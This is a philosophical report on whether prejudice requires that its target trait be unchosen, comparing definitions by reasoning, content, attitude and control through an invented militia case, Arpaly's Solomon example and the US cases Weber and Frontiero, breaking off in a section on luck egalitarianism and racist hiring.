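# Prejudice, Unchosen Traits and Individual Guilt

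## The question and the terms it needs

Prejudice is an adverse attitude to a group of people, or to a person as a member of that group. Racism and sexism are the standard examples. Nobody chooses their race, sex or place of birth, and many people think prejudice consists in holding against people something they did not choose and cannot change. In this report, the control condition is the requirement that the trait be unchosen and unchangeable.

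The control condition seems to fit racism well enough, but it seems less suited to groups that many members chose to join, such as political parties, churches, gangs and armies. The members of a party or an army can differ enormously in what they have done, so a single verdict on all of them looks unfair whether or not they chose to join. But if prejudice is judging people by what they cannot control, someone who accepts the condition might call that verdict fair, or at least say that it could not be prejudice.

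Whether people chose to belong to a group is a separate question from whether its members are equally at fault. In everyday talk about prejudice, people treat the two questions as one, and the vocabulary adds to the confusion.

### Prejudice, stereotypes and discrimination

The definition of prejudice as an adverse attitude is provisional, because writers on the subject disagree about what else the word requires. Their definitions often don't mention whether the targeted trait must be unchosen. In a 1954 definition quoted in *The Origins of Prejudice*, the psychologist Gordon Allport described ethnic prejudice as "an antipathy based upon a faulty and inflexible generalization", and added that it puts its object at a disadvantage "not merited by his own misconduct". He objects to the bad reasoning and the undeserved disadvantage. Macmillan's *The Nature of Prejudice*, a social psychology textbook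 chapter, includes communists among its examples of target groups, along with African Americans, women and the old, although people can presumably stop being communists.

A stereotype is a belief or association that links a group with a trait, whether or not it is accurate. Much stereotyping is mundane and some of it is useful, though in ordinary speech the word implies a mistake. *Stereotyping as Discrimination* (Beeghly 2021) describes a summer camp counsellor who keeps calling a six-year-old "he" because the child wears athletic shorts and a cap. An employee in an Apple shop suspects that an approaching elderly customer cannot work a new phone. A panicked parent runs into an emergency room and takes the person in the white coat for a doctor. In Beeghly's own example, a bus passenger looks out of the window while silently guessing the race, job and stop of a woman in the back seat.

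Beeghly defines stereotyping an individual as judging that person by real or apparent group membership. The counsellor only sorts the child into a type. The Apple employee sorts the customer and then infers something further. That inference can be wrong even when the sorting is right, because a customer who really is old may have spent forty years as an engineer.

People usually express stereotypes as generics, which are generalisations that do not specify how many members of the group they cover. "Ducks lay eggs" is a generic, and people still accept it after learning that drakes do not lay eggs. This makes generics hard to refute, and it also makes it hard to tell what a speaker is committed to by using one. *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* (Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues, 2026) points out that "Mosquitos carry the West Nile virus" sounds right although only about 1% of mosquitos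 carry it, while "Canadians are right-handed" sounds wrong although about 80% of Canadians are.

One explanation, championed by the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie, is that people accept a generic even when few members of the group have the trait, if the trait is dangerous. Hermans and colleagues tested this against several statistical theories. They showed 175 students figures for how many members of two invented alien groups had some feature, then asked how justifiable a generic about one of the groups was. The share of the group with the feature accounted for about 66% of the variation in the ratings. Danger made a small difference, and only when roughly half the group had the feature. So people who are shown the figures seem fairly sensible about generics. The experiment cannot show whether they are as sensible about real peoples, whose figures they mostly have not seen.

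Discrimination is, at least in the central cases, something a person, a rule or an institution does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* defines it generically as disadvantaging someone because of a trait they have. The entry's example is an employer who dislikes women and fires an employee because she is a woman. Even if she finds a better-paid job the following week, the employer has discriminated against her, because losing this job was itself a disadvantage.

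Under that definition, discrimination isn't necessarily wrong. A bar that refuses to serve a fifteen-year-old disadvantages someone because of a trait, and few people object. In conversation the word nearly always carries an accusation, so it needs care, but there is a good case for the neutral sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson warns that people who build wrongness into the definition can slip in moral assumptions without defending them. The neutral sense also raises an awkward case for the control condition early on. An employer can discriminate against someone for being married or for holding a religious belief, and people do choose to marry.

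### Ways of belonging, and ways of answering for a wrong

A group by birth is one that people belong to without choosing it, such as an ethnic group. A group by joining is one that they belong to through an act of their own, such as a political party, a trade union or a militia.

Dividing groups into voluntary and involuntary is too simple. The philosopher Jan Narveson, whose scheme appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), asks separately whether people were free to enter a group and whether they are free to leave. A chess club is voluntary in both respects. A child whose parents raise it in a church did not choose to enter but can usually leave as an adult. Someone who joins a gang that kills deserters chose to enter but cannot safely leave. An ethnic group is voluntary in neither respect. Narveson claims that a member's responsibility for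 what the group does shrinks in that order and may disappear by the end of the list. Other critics of collective blame similarly object that blaming people for a membership they could not have chosen separates responsibility from control.

In this report, guilt means being at fault for a wrong. It comes in degrees, and on the usual view it depends on what a person did, knew, and could have avoided. It is different from the feeling of guilt, since someone can feel terrible about a grandfather's crimes without being at fault for them.

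Liability means having to bear a burden or answer for a wrong, and a person can be liable without being guilty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* gives two examples. British and American law sometimes holds parents liable for what their young children do, and the US Navy sometimes cancels shore leave for all the enlisted sailors on a ship because several of them misbehaved. The captain need not think the whole crew is guilty. The rough idea is that sailors will keep an eye on one another if all of them are punished, although according to the entry the practice hurts morale and mostly fails.

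The political theorist Hannah Arendt distinguished guilt from liability. In *Collective Responsibility*, Arendt (1987) argues that a person can be liable for things that others did, but guilt attaches to an act and "always singles out" the one who took part in it. Arendt also worried about the practical effect of blaming too widely. In Germany after the war, the cry "We are all guilty" sounded noble but sheltered the people who had actually done wrong. As Arendt put it, "Where all are guilty, nobody is." Arendt had no wish to let the guilty off, and this warning gives a reason to doubt that a sweeping verdict must at least be a severe one.

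### The militia and the village

The following example is invented, and simple on purpose. A militia of 100 men burned a village. The militia had recruited all of them from one people, which numbers 10,000. Inside the militia:

- 5 men gave the orders.
- 20 set the fires.
- 25 guarded the roads.
- 30 did supply work, and knew the plan.
- 20 were conscripts, and nobody had told them anything.

The people is a group by birth. The militia is a group by joining for the 80 men who volunteered, but not for the 20 conscripts. For them it is closer to the bottom of Narveson's list, since they did not join freely and probably cannot leave safely. So asking whether one verdict is fair on "a group its members chose to join" misdescribes one man in five, and real armed groups are rarely simpler than this.

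Now suppose an outsider hears about the fire. There are at least four judgements the outsider might make:

1. "This people is cruel."
2. "This man belongs to that people, so he is suspect."
3. "Everyone in the militia is guilty."
4. "Everyone in the militia is equally guilty."

An angry person can make all four in quick succession, but the claims need quite different support. Someone could consistently accept one and reject the rest.

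### What could be wrong with each judgement

"This people is cruel" is a generic, so the outsider has not said how many of the 10,000 are supposed to be cruel. The evidence covers only the militia, which is one percent of the people. About one percent of mosquitos carry the West Nile virus, and "Mosquitos carry the West Nile virus" sounds fine. Why doesn't "This people is cruel" sound fine too?

One answer is that the inference is bad. Peterson (2026), in *Racism*, lists the usual faults in racist belief, including hasty generalisation from limited experience and a habit of noticing the cases that fit while ignoring those that do not. Here the outsider has left out the 9,900 people who burned nothing. Another answer concerns what such a sentence communicates. Wodak and Leslie examine a father's generic remark to his children about Black people, and argue that it communicates that one racial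 group is essentially different from another. If that is right, "this people is cruel" tells the listener something about the nature of the people, and no count of arsonists could support that. The outsider might reply that the remark was about customs or leaders, or about how many of the other 9,900 cheered. Those claims could be true, but they would need evidence beyond the fire itself.

The inference "This man belongs to that people, so he is suspect" moves from the group to one person. It is a stereotype of an individual in Beeghly's sense, and if soldiers at a checkpoint hold the man for six hours because of it, it has led to discrimination in the neutral sense. Beeghly would also argue that the suspicion can itself be discrimination, even if nobody voices it. The man did not choose his people, he may never have met a militiaman, and the outsider's reasoning is not based on anything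 he did.

Still, the judgement is not plainly irrational. The militia recruited only from this people, so a detective looking for the arsonists has a reason to begin with them rather than their neighbours. Peterson counts a step from group to individual as a fault only if it is "unjustified", so some such steps may be justified. Calling the man a "suspect" could mean only that he is slightly more likely to be an arsonist than a foreigner is, which is true but not very interesting. It could also mean that he probably did it, or that he must prove he did not, which is a much worse claim. People who make the judgement tend to act on the second meaning, even though they defend only the first.

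The outsider who says "everyone in the militia is guilty" is now judging men by their membership of an organisation rather than by birth. The control condition is therefore no objection to the claim, at least for the 80 volunteers. The obvious problem is the 20 conscripts. If guilt depends on what a person knew and could have avoided, they look innocent of the burning, because nobody told them anything. Some may still be guilty, since the example leaves out what they guessed when the carts went out full of fuel and what would have happened to a man who asked.

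The outsider might also mean that the militia as a body is to blame. Some philosophers think that groups can be guilty in their own right, but even then the members' guilt is a separate question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter French, who defends blaming groups, holds that we cannot infer from a group's blameworthiness either that any particular member is blameworthy or that the members are not. Or the outsider might want all 100 men to help pay for rebuilding the village. That is a demand about liability, which could be fair or unfair to the conscripts but does not require calling them guilty.

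Even without the conscripts, "everyone in the militia is equally guilty" covers both the man who ordered the fire and the man who loaded flour. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers would assign responsibility by contribution, so that the leaders of a looting mob bear more responsibility than those who hung about at its edges. This is harder to apply than it sounds. Joel Feinberg, the legal philosopher whose work began much of this debate, pointed out that contributions vary in initiative, authority and the importance of the task, which have no common measure. It is unclear, for example, whether a guard who turned back fleeing villagers did more or less than a man who lit a roof.

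Michael Zimmerman denies that responsibility is divided among participants. Suppose several people push a boulder off a cliff and onto a car. If responsibility came in portions, each of them could reduce his own by inviting a friend to help push, which is absurd. Zimmerman concludes that every participant is fully responsible, except in cases such as that of a teenager whom the others forced to take part. On that view, each of the 80 men who knew is responsible for the whole burning, not an eightieth of it. But two men can both be fully responsible for the same fire while one is more to blame, because he planned it for a month and the other went along but hated it. Zimmerman's argument therefore does not by itself show that the outsider is right to say "equally".

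## Four ways to define prejudice

An outsider who calls all 100 militiamen equally guilty may simply be mistaken. Whether the outsider is also prejudiced depends on what the word requires beyond an adverse attitude, and people who use it have at least four different things in mind:

1. Faulty reasoning: a prejudice is an adverse judgement of a group that someone forms or keeps without proper regard to the evidence.
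2. Content: a prejudice is a negative stereotype of a group, and through the group of its members, however the believer came by it.
3. Attitude: a prejudice is any negative attitude to a group and its members on account of their membership.
4. Control: a prejudice is an adverse judgement of a group for a trait that its members did not choose and cannot change.

The definitions by reasoning, content and attitude do not include control as a condition. Psychologists and philosophers have defended all three in print. The control definition is popular in conversation, but it is hard to find an authority who defines prejudice that way.

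### Reasoning, content and attitude

Allport's version of the faulty-reasoning definition, quoted in *The Origins of Prejudice*, counts a prejudgement as a prejudice only if it is "not reversible when exposed to new knowledge". Everybody prejudges, and most of us get things wrong. People can discuss and correct an ordinary mistake calmly, but they tend to grow emotional when someone contradicts a prejudice.

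The philosopher Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), describes a prejudice as a judgement "made or maintained without proper regard to the evidence". This is a little wider than Allport's test. Suppose a landlord decides after one bad tenant that students are filthy, then drops the idea on meeting a clean one. The landlord was briefly prejudiced by Fricker's definition but only mistaken by Allport's. Robert Vinten, in *On Prejudice* (2025), treats the two definitions as versions of one standard account.

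Neither version specifies how much evidence is enough. Allport admitted that this is hard to say, and remarked that prejudiced people almost always claim to have plenty.

The content definition comes from the philosopher Endre Begby, whose book *Prejudice* (2021) calls a prejudice a "negatively charged stereotype" that targets a group and, by extension, its members. "Negatively charged" means only that the stereotype is unflattering. The definition doesn't depend on how the believer reasoned, so a person could hold a prejudice on good evidence. Begby's earlier paper, *The Epistemology of Prejudice*, also required the stereotype to be false. The book drops that requirement, which matters for the later discussion of accurate statistics.

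The social psychologist Rupert Brown, whom Vinten quotes, gives the broadest definition. He defines prejudice as "a negative attitude, emotion or behaviour" towards members of a group because they belong to it. Including behaviour blurs the line between prejudice and discrimination, so a definition that covers only attitudes is clearer.

Many textbook definitions combine different elements. Allport's 1954 definition combines a hostile feeling with bad reasoning, and many later textbooks follow it, according to Sibley and Barlow, who edited a Cambridge handbook on the psychology of prejudice. EBSCO's reference entry *Prejudice and social psychology* defines prejudice as a "rigid and typically negative attitude". In practice, though, psychologists often use the word for dislike of a group without asking whether the dislike is reasonable. Robin Bergh and Mark Brandt, for example, sort prejudice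 in the United States into prejudice against marginalised groups, privileged or conservative groups, and unconventional groups. They include conservatives even though conservatives can change their minds.

### The control condition, stated exactly

Allport came closest to a control condition when he remarked that prejudice puts people at a disadvantage they have not earned by misconduct. But someone who converts to Buddhism at forty has made a choice without doing anything wrong, so the convert can be a victim of prejudice under Allport's remark but not under the control condition. The Oxford dictionary that Vinten consults defines prejudice by a lack of reason or experience, and does not mention choice either.

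The condition that the trait be unchosen is much more common in writing about discrimination. Some writers on human rights law contrast unequal treatment for traits people cannot control, such as sex or skin colour, with unequal treatment for behaviour they chose. That contrast could easily carry over into discussions of prejudice, since the standard examples overlap heavily.

Popular definitions of prejudice are loose. Under a stricter one, a negative judgement of a group is a prejudice only if it faults people for the trait that makes them members, and they neither chose that trait nor can change it.

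This definition uses the phrase "the trait that makes them members" because a prejudiced judgement usually involves two traits. Someone who says "this people is lazy" picks out the group by descent and then accuses it of laziness. The condition has to apply to descent, because people can presumably stop being lazy. If it applied to laziness, the most ordinary racist remark would not count as prejudice.

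The stricter version also requires that the trait be both unchosen and unchangeable, but a trait can be one without the other. Someone raised in a church did not choose it but can leave later, while a man with a criminal record for something he did at nineteen chose the act but can never undo it. Neither the church nor the record meets this requirement. Both would qualify if the trait only had to be unchosen or unchangeable, which would make the condition much broader.

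A definition based on control must also specify whose control matters. Some followers of a religion converted, others grew up in it, and a few live where leaving is dangerous. Someone who despises all of them would be prejudiced against only some, although the attitude is the same in each case. The definition must also refer to actual control, not what the person judging believes about it. Otherwise a person could escape the charge of prejudice by being wrong about which traits people choose.

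Finally, "only if" makes lack of control necessary for prejudice. The definition in the list above also makes it sufficient, which is hard to defend. "Blind people should not fly airliners" is an adverse judgement about a trait that most blind people did not choose and cannot change, but it is not a prejudice. Only the claim that lack of control is necessary is therefore worth debating.

### Solomon goes to university

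The dispute between the faulty-reasoning and content definitions has mostly centered on one example, which the philosopher Nomy Arpaly invented in 2003 and Fricker later used. Solomon, a boy in a small, isolated farming community in a poor country, believes that women are not half as competent as men at abstract thinking. He has never met a woman who pursued it, the local library's books of abstract thought are all by men, and the men he knows agree that women are not capable of it.

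Arpaly and Fricker do not think Solomon reasons badly at this stage, because he has followed the evidence he had, which was misleading. Then he wins a place at a university and studies beside women who are plainly good at abstract thought. Fricker says that if he still believes what he believed in the village, the belief turns out to be irrational and a prejudice.

Begby thinks this verdict is too quick. Solomon believes a generic, "women are less intelligent than men", and people keep generics in spite of exceptions, as they keep "ducks lay eggs" even though drakes don't. The verdict would be right if he believed that every woman is worse at abstract thought than every man, because one clever woman would refute that, but hardly anyone believes such a thing about any group. Solomon presumably has a dim male relative, whom Begby calls Cousin Ron, and knows that Ron is no cleverer than most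 women, so he already accepts that ability varies among men and among women.

Begby pictures Solomon's belief as two overlapping bell curves for intelligence, with the women's curve a little lower. Universities select for intelligence, so Solomon would expect the women at a university to come from the top of their curve. The intelligent women he meets there therefore fit his belief, and Begby sees no clear reason why he must give it up.

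If Solomon began with such a low opinion of women that the curves barely overlapped, what he finds at the university should surprise him. Begby says he should then move the curves closer together, which still leaves women lower on average. Solomon would have responded correctly to the evidence and, in Begby's view, would still be prejudiced.

An example with invented numbers shows the limits of this defence. Suppose Solomon is 90% sure that women are on average worse at abstract thought. He expects 95% of the women at a selective university to impress him whether or not he is right about women in general, so meeting them gives him no evidence either way and he should stay at 90%. But the women he talks to on buses and in shops have not been selected. Suppose each of them has a 30% chance of impressing him if he is right and a 50% chance if he is wrong. If half of the first 20 impress him,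 his confidence should fall to about 61%, and if half of the first 40 do, it should fall to about 22%.

Begby agrees that enough encounters of this kind would oblige Solomon to change his mind, but thinks that they are rare and provide only weak evidence. Most conversations overheard on a bus are inane, whoever is having them, and a sexist society may keep clever women out of the places where Solomon would meet them.

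Another objection is that Solomon ought to look for better evidence. Begby accepts that this has some merit, but doubts that Solomon differs from everyone else in this respect. Many people believe that used car salesmen are dishonest, based on anecdotes they have never checked. Fricker uses the same stereotype as an example of one that people may reasonably rely on. Begby argues that if we don't investigate car salesmen, it is unfair to hold Solomon to a higher standard only because his stereotype happens to be false.

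### Counting women is not the only evidence

The bell curves make Solomon's belief more statistical than most generics. Paul Silva (2018), in *A Bayesian explanation of the irrationality of sexist and racist beliefs*, points out that "ducks lay eggs" is not a claim about the average duck, and says that Begby sometimes treats generics as claims about averages. Silva still thinks Solomon will normally have to give up the belief. In Silva's version of the story, Solomon meets intelligent women all over the city as well as in lectures. As he grows more confident about how likely women are to be intelligent, it can become irrational for him to keep the generic, even though it does not state a number.

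Giulia Napolitano (2023), in *Prejudice, generics, and resistance to evidence*, asks what kind of generic a prejudice is. "American barns are red" is true simply because many American barns are red. "Sea turtles are long-lived" is true, although most sea turtles die young, because being a sea turtle explains why some of them live long.

Napolitano argues that prejudices usually involve an explanation. Hardly anyone who says "Muslims are terrorists" thinks that most Muslims are. Those who say it think that whatever makes the few terrorists Muslim also makes them terrorists. This makes the belief even harder to refute than Begby supposed, since no number of peaceful Muslims counts against it. But a different kind of evidence can. Olivier Lemeire, whom Napolitano cites, suggests replying that the same religious beliefs lead other people to live peacefully, so those beliefs cannot explain the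 terrorism.

At university, Solomon gets evidence beyond the women in his classes. He will learn that many disciplines shut women out. People will tell him that women are not less intelligent by nature, and some will object when his opinion shows. He will also meet clever women whose cleverness he cannot explain away by special circumstances. All of this bears on whether being a woman explains anything about a person's capacity for abstract thought, and Napolitano concludes that it should at least make him less sure of his opinion.

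Begby compares Solomon with Harry Potter, who believes on his friend Ron's word that members of Slytherin, one of the houses at his school, are slimy. Harry keeps this belief even after meeting some decent ones. Readers do not usually call him prejudiced, and Begby suspects this is only because Harry is right. Napolitano's explanation is better. If the novels make Slytherins slimy by nature, Harry will never come across evidence that they are not, whereas Solomon is surrounded by evidence about women.

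This is a good reply about Solomon, but it doesn't show that a prejudice must be irrational, as Napolitano says. Begby has a variant in which a young man called Ahmed leaves his village for the only mixed-sex campus in Saudi Arabia. Ahmed may never meet the evidence that should change Solomon's mind. Begby thinks Ahmed is prejudiced but reasons well. A follower of Fricker can answer that we don't yet know whether Ahmed is prejudiced, because his belief hasn't been tested. Both sides could agree on everything Ahmed has seen and believes, and still disagree about what "prejudiced" means. So we can't use stories of this kind to decide between the definitions, however detailed they are.

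It is also unclear how often such cases occur. Alex Madva (2022), in *Shadowboxing with Social Justice Warriors*, complains that nearly all of Begby's characters are extremely isolated from the truth, and doubts that anyone ever denied that people so isolated could reasonably believe something false. Robin McKenna, in a review of *Prejudice*, notes that Begby aims to show that prejudiced beliefs can be justified under certain conditions, not that they often are. The importance of generics is also in some doubt. Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues, in *Giving Generic Language Another Thought*, report that several recent studies challenge the idea of a special link between generics and stereotyping.

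Begby does have a practical reason for separating prejudice from bad reasoning. In *Prejudiced Belief* (2021), a post on a Cardiff University blog, Begby argues that someone who suffers discrimination should not have to prove that the culprit ought to have known better. A woman whom Solomon turns down for a job has lost the job whether or not his village misled him. He may be liable to compensate her without deserving blame. That seems right, but defining prejudice as faulty reasoning would not prevent her from claiming compensation. She could still argue that he owes it because he discriminated against her, even if he did so because of an honest mistake.

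### Vinten's defence of the standard account

Begby also makes an argument that does not depend on Solomon. People seem to define prejudice in two ways. They describe it as a fault in reasoning, but they also teach the word by pointing to examples, which they recognise without asking how anybody reasoned. Allport's book opens with a white truck driver in Rhodesia who calls some idle Africans "lazy brutes". A few hours later, he sees Africans singing as they heave two-hundred-pound sacks and calls them "savages". Most readers can recognise this as prejudice without knowing what evidence the driver had. If prejudice is whatever such examples have in common, a rational person might be prejudiced.

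Vinten replies that Allport never offered these examples as a definition. Allport labels them "group scorn", and a few pages later says that prejudice is group scorn without warrant. Vinten suggests that writers can leave the faulty reasoning out of their examples because likely readers of a book on prejudice seldom meet anyone who holds such beliefs on good grounds. This explains why the examples sound complete, but it leaves open what to say about someone who does hold such a belief on good grounds. Vinten concedes that the line between an honest mistake and a prejudice is trickier than Allport and Fricker allow.

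The stronger part of Vinten's defence is a set of cases that the content definition gets wrong. Several of them come from other critics:

- Fricker objected to Brown's definition that it makes anyone who thinks badly of a neo-Nazi for being a neo-Nazi prejudiced. Vinten finds the same result in Begby's.
- Jessie Munton imagines a doctor who knows that a certain population tends to die young. Dying young is a negative trait, so the doctor seems to hold a negatively charged stereotype.
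- Thomas Kelly compares people's attitudes to the claim that men are more violent than women. One person believes it on solid evidence, and another refuses to believe it, against the evidence, because he would like the sexes to be equally peaceful. Under Begby's definition the believer is prejudiced and the refuser is not, and Kelly thinks this is the wrong way round.

Kelly also describes someone who accepts the claim out of hostility to men and has never looked at the evidence. Under the faulty-reasoning definition, this person is prejudiced even though the belief is true, and that classification seems correct.

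Some of Vinten's other cases are weaker. Kelly points out that a person can be prejudiced against one individual, such as a man called Smith, without thinking about any group. The English word does allow this, but Begby could reply that the book is about prejudice against groups. Vinten also observes that prejudices do not always take the form of generics. The jury in *To Kill a Mockingbird* convicts a Black man on the assumption that all Black people lie, which is a universal claim rather than a generic. Begby's account of generics therefore does not cover every prejudice, but Begby only said that it covers the typical ones.

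Vinten appeals throughout to how people ordinarily use the word. Begby offers a working definition and admits that it departs from ordinary use, so usage alone can't refute it. But the question here is what "prejudice" means, and most of the evidence for that is usage, which favours Vinten.

### The definitions on seven cases

In the table, the contempt for a religion and the dislike of a party's voters are both attitudes to people. This matters because someone can think a doctrine silly without thinking less of those who believe it. The statistic is that men commit more violent crime than women, and the person who believes it has looked at the figures and has nothing against men.

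| Case | Faulty reasoning | Content | Attitude | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race hatred | Yes, in nearly every real case | Yes, if a stereotype goes with it | Yes | Yes |
| Contempt for a religion's followers | Depends on the evidence | Yes, if a stereotype goes with it | Yes | No, if they can leave |
| Dislike of a party's voters | Depends on the evidence | Yes, if a stereotype goes with it | Yes | No |
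| Hatred of rapists | No | Yes, read literally | Yes | No |
| Accurate, unflattering statistic | No | Yes in Begby's book, no in the earlier paper | No | Yes, if believing it counts as judging men adversely |
| Solomon in the village | No | Yes | Only if a low opinion is enough without dislike | Yes |
| Solomon at the university | Disputed | Yes | Only if a low opinion is enough without dislike | Yes |

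Race hatred is the only case on which all four definitions roughly agree. Race is unchosen, and racist beliefs are also badly supported, unflattering and hostile, so examples of racism don't show which feature matters. Someone who learned the word "prejudice" entirely from such examples could hold any of the four definitions without noticing which. This probably explains much of the control condition's appeal.

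The attitude definition is too broad because it counts both hatred of rapists and hatred of a race as prejudice. But it can be useful to survey researchers, who can ask people which groups they dislike, and which of those dislikes they consider acceptable, without first deciding which are fair.

The content definition has the same difficulty with rapists, and it also has difficulty with the accurate statistic. Napolitano would fix the definition by excluding merely statistical beliefs. Some of these are true because of past prejudice, such as the belief that Black Americans are on average less wealthy than white Americans, and anyone who wants to change that has to know it. The revised definition would still count it as prejudice to think that Black Americans are poorer because they are lazy by nature.

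The best point in favour of the control definition is that it correctly implies that thinking badly of rapists is not prejudice. But the faulty-reasoning definition gives the same answer for a different reason. Thinking badly of rapists doesn't require a shaky generalisation, because everyone in the group has raped someone. Allport similarly denied that most Americans' hostility to Nazi leaders during the war was prejudice, because there was abundant evidence of what the party did. He could have argued that Nazi leaders had chosen to be Nazi leaders, but he relied on the evidence instead.

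To separate the two explanations, we need a baseless belief about a group that people choose to join. Suppose a man has an unpleasant cousin who votes for a certain party, and concludes from this that the party's voters beat their children. When friends show him figures and introduce him to kind parents who vote for the party, he gets angry and holds his belief more firmly. Most people would call him prejudiced, but under the control condition he can't be, because the voters could have voted for someone else.

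The militia example gives a similar result. If the outsider learns that 20 of the men were conscripts who knew nothing, but still insists that everyone in the militia is guilty, that belief is a prejudice by Allport's test. Under the control condition, it would not be a prejudice against the 80 volunteers but might be one against the conscripts, even though the outsider made one judgement about all 100 men and kept it for one bad reason.

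The faulty-reasoning definition also has trouble with a person who hates a race but holds no particular belief about it, since there may be no judgement to test against evidence. Defining prejudice as "an antipathy without sufficient warrant" would cover that person, and is close to what Allport had in mind. Solomon in the village is a harder case, because many people would call his belief sexist whatever he had read. A defender of the definition has to say either that a belief can be sexist without being a prejudice or that Solomon is prejudiced and blameless. McKenna suggests that a belief can be defective just because it is false, however well the believer reasoned. Solomon's belief would then be defective from the start, but this would not make Solomon himself at fault.

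None of these repairs makes choice part of the definition. A defender of the control condition can still claim, more modestly, that prejudice against people for what they cannot help is worse than other prejudice, or that discrimination based on such traits is especially unfair. These moral claims need moral arguments, which a definition of prejudice can't supply.

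## The argument that people should not be judged for what they cannot control

People who think it unfair to hold someone's race against them often have an argument like this in mind:

1. Blame and burdens should track responsibility.
2. Nobody is responsible for what they could not control.
3. Nobody controls their race, sex or place of birth.
4. So it is unfair to blame or burden people for their race, sex or place of birth.

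This control argument contains no claim about prejudice, so it could be sound even though the control condition is a poor definition of prejudice. The first two premises are harder to defend than the third, which few people would dispute.

Philosophers call the second premise the Control Principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) states that we can morally assess people for something only to the extent that it depends on factors under their control. It follows that two people deserve the same moral assessment if they differ only in ways that neither controlled. The principle fits ordinary reactions well. If a woman steps on your toes and you learn that somebody pushed her, you stop blaming her.

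### Weber and Frontiero

American judges have used the control argument against laws that disadvantage people for their birth or sex. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Weber v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Co.* (1972) concerned compensation for the death of Henry Stokes in 1967 after an injury at work in Louisiana. Stokes had been living with Willie Mae Weber, their child, and four children from his marriage to a woman who was in a mental hospital. Weber gave birth to their second child after he died.

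Louisiana law gave priority to children born in marriage. Children born outside it received only what was left over, unless their father had formally acknowledged them. The four children of the marriage used up the maximum, so Weber's two got nothing. Stokes could not have acknowledged them, because he and Weber had not been free to marry.

The Court ruled for Weber's children. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that "legal burdens should bear some relationship to individual responsibility or wrongdoing", and that no child is responsible for being born. Powell also thought the law did not deter affairs, because people do not avoid them for fear that a future child might miss out on workers' compensation.

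In addition to the control argument, Powell argued that the law's distinction had little to do with the purpose of the compensation, which was to support a dead worker's dependants. The child already living with Stokes depended on him as much as the other four did. Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented, pointed out that Louisiana also put parents ahead of first cousins, however dependent a cousin might be. Few people would call that ranking unfair, even though nobody chooses to be a cousin.

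The argument also doesn't cover people who could have changed their position. In 1979 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Georgia law that stopped a father from suing over the death of a child he had never legitimated. Four justices held that the reasoning in *Weber* did not apply because the law did not treat the children themselves differently.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973) extended the argument to sex. Sharron Frontiero, an air force lieutenant, applied for a housing allowance and medical care for her husband Joseph, a student. A serviceman got these benefits for his wife automatically, but a servicewoman had to prove that her husband relied on her for more than half of his support. Joseph's expenses were about $354 a month and he received $205 in veterans' benefits, so he relied on her for at most 42% of his support.

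Eight of the nine justices sided with Frontiero. Justice William Brennan called sex "an immutable characteristic determined solely by the accident of birth" and quoted Powell's sentence about legal burdens. But Brennan added that sex, unlike intelligence or physical disability, often has no bearing on a person's abilities. People don't choose their intelligence or disabilities either, so lack of control could not have been enough for his argument. Only three other justices joined Brennan's opinion. Powell and two others agreed that Frontiero should win, but thought the Court should not treat sex like race while the states were still debating the Equal Rights Amendment.

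### One premise against two kinds of unfairness

Powell was thinking about babies, but the first premise also applies to adults who may have done something wrong. If blame should match responsibility, a court should not blame the militia's conscripts, who knew nothing of the plan, as much as the men who ordered the fire. Judging guilt case by case therefore rests on the same premise as the objection to judging people by birth.

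A man who volunteers for a militia is responsible for joining, and perhaps for whatever he could foresee when he did. It does not follow that he is responsible for everything the other 99 men do, so the fact that the members joined does not by itself make a single verdict on the militia fair. Someone who objects to racism because people should be blamed only for what they are responsible for has the same reason to object to "everyone in the militia is equally guilty".

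The first premise also provides a better answer to most bigots than "they can't help where they were born". Bigots rarely blame people just for being born somewhere. They say that people from there steal, and people can control whether they steal, so it is better to answer that the particular man they are judging has not stolen anything.

### Luck egalitarianism

Luck egalitarianism is the view that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no choice of their own. Its defenders drew on the philosopher John Rawls, who objected to letting people's shares of wealth depend on natural talent, social background and accident. Many of them treat the results of choices differently, and may think that society owes more to someone who lost a house in an earthquake than to someone who gambled one away.

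The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to argue from luck to equality. The positive argument is that people do not control their talents or the circumstances of their birth, that it is wrong for them to have advantages or disadvantages they are not responsible for, and that justice therefore requires redistribution. Proponents of the negative argument presume that equality is fair, and mention luck only to answer people who say they have earned what they have. If these people are not responsible for their advantages, they do not deserve them, so redistribution does not wrong them.

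Only the positive argument includes anything like the first premise of the control argument. The negative argument implies that we may tax the lucky, but not that burdening the unlucky is wrong. According to the encyclopedia, the positive argument has attracted much criticism, and many luck egalitarians may rely on the negative one instead. So luck egalitarianism supports the control argument less than it first appears to.

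The philosopher Frej Klem Thomsen, in *But some groups are more equal than others* (2011), asks whether luck egalitarianism could explain why race and sex belong on a list of protected traits and other traits do not. One difficulty is that "a trait you cannot help having" could mean a trait you are not responsible for acquiring or a trait you cannot now change. Suppose one man drives recklessly, crashes and can never walk again, so he is responsible for a disability he cannot change. Another loses the use of his legs in an accident that was not his fault, but could have a treatment that would cure him.

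Lawyers who speak of immutable traits are concerned with whether a person can change them. Luck egalitarians usually care more about how the person came to have the trait, and Thomsen sees no good reason for them to consider only whether the person can change it in the future. But if the past counts, each person would need a separate list of unchosen traits instead of one fixed list for everyone, because people can acquire almost any trait without choosing it.

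In *Suspect Classifications, Immutability, and Moral Responsibility*, the law professor Michael Gentithes argues that governments should not classify people by traits for which they bear no moral responsibility, even if those traits can change during a person's life. The control argument can take the same position, since it doesn't need a fixed list of traits.

But relying on each person's past has a strange result. Suppose an employer finds wheelchairs unpleasant and turns away both injured drivers, without knowing how either was hurt. The control argument gives a reason to condemn his treatment of the careful driver but not of the reckless one, even though he treated both the same way. Most people would say he wronged both men, and for the same reason.

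### What is wrong with racist hiring

Tom Campbell, whom Thomsen quotes, argues that a requirement should be judged by whether it is proper, not simply by whether people can meet it. If a cheap, safe pill let anyone change their skin colour, a firm that told Black applicants to take it or look for work elsewhere would still be treating them outrageously, even though they could control their colour.

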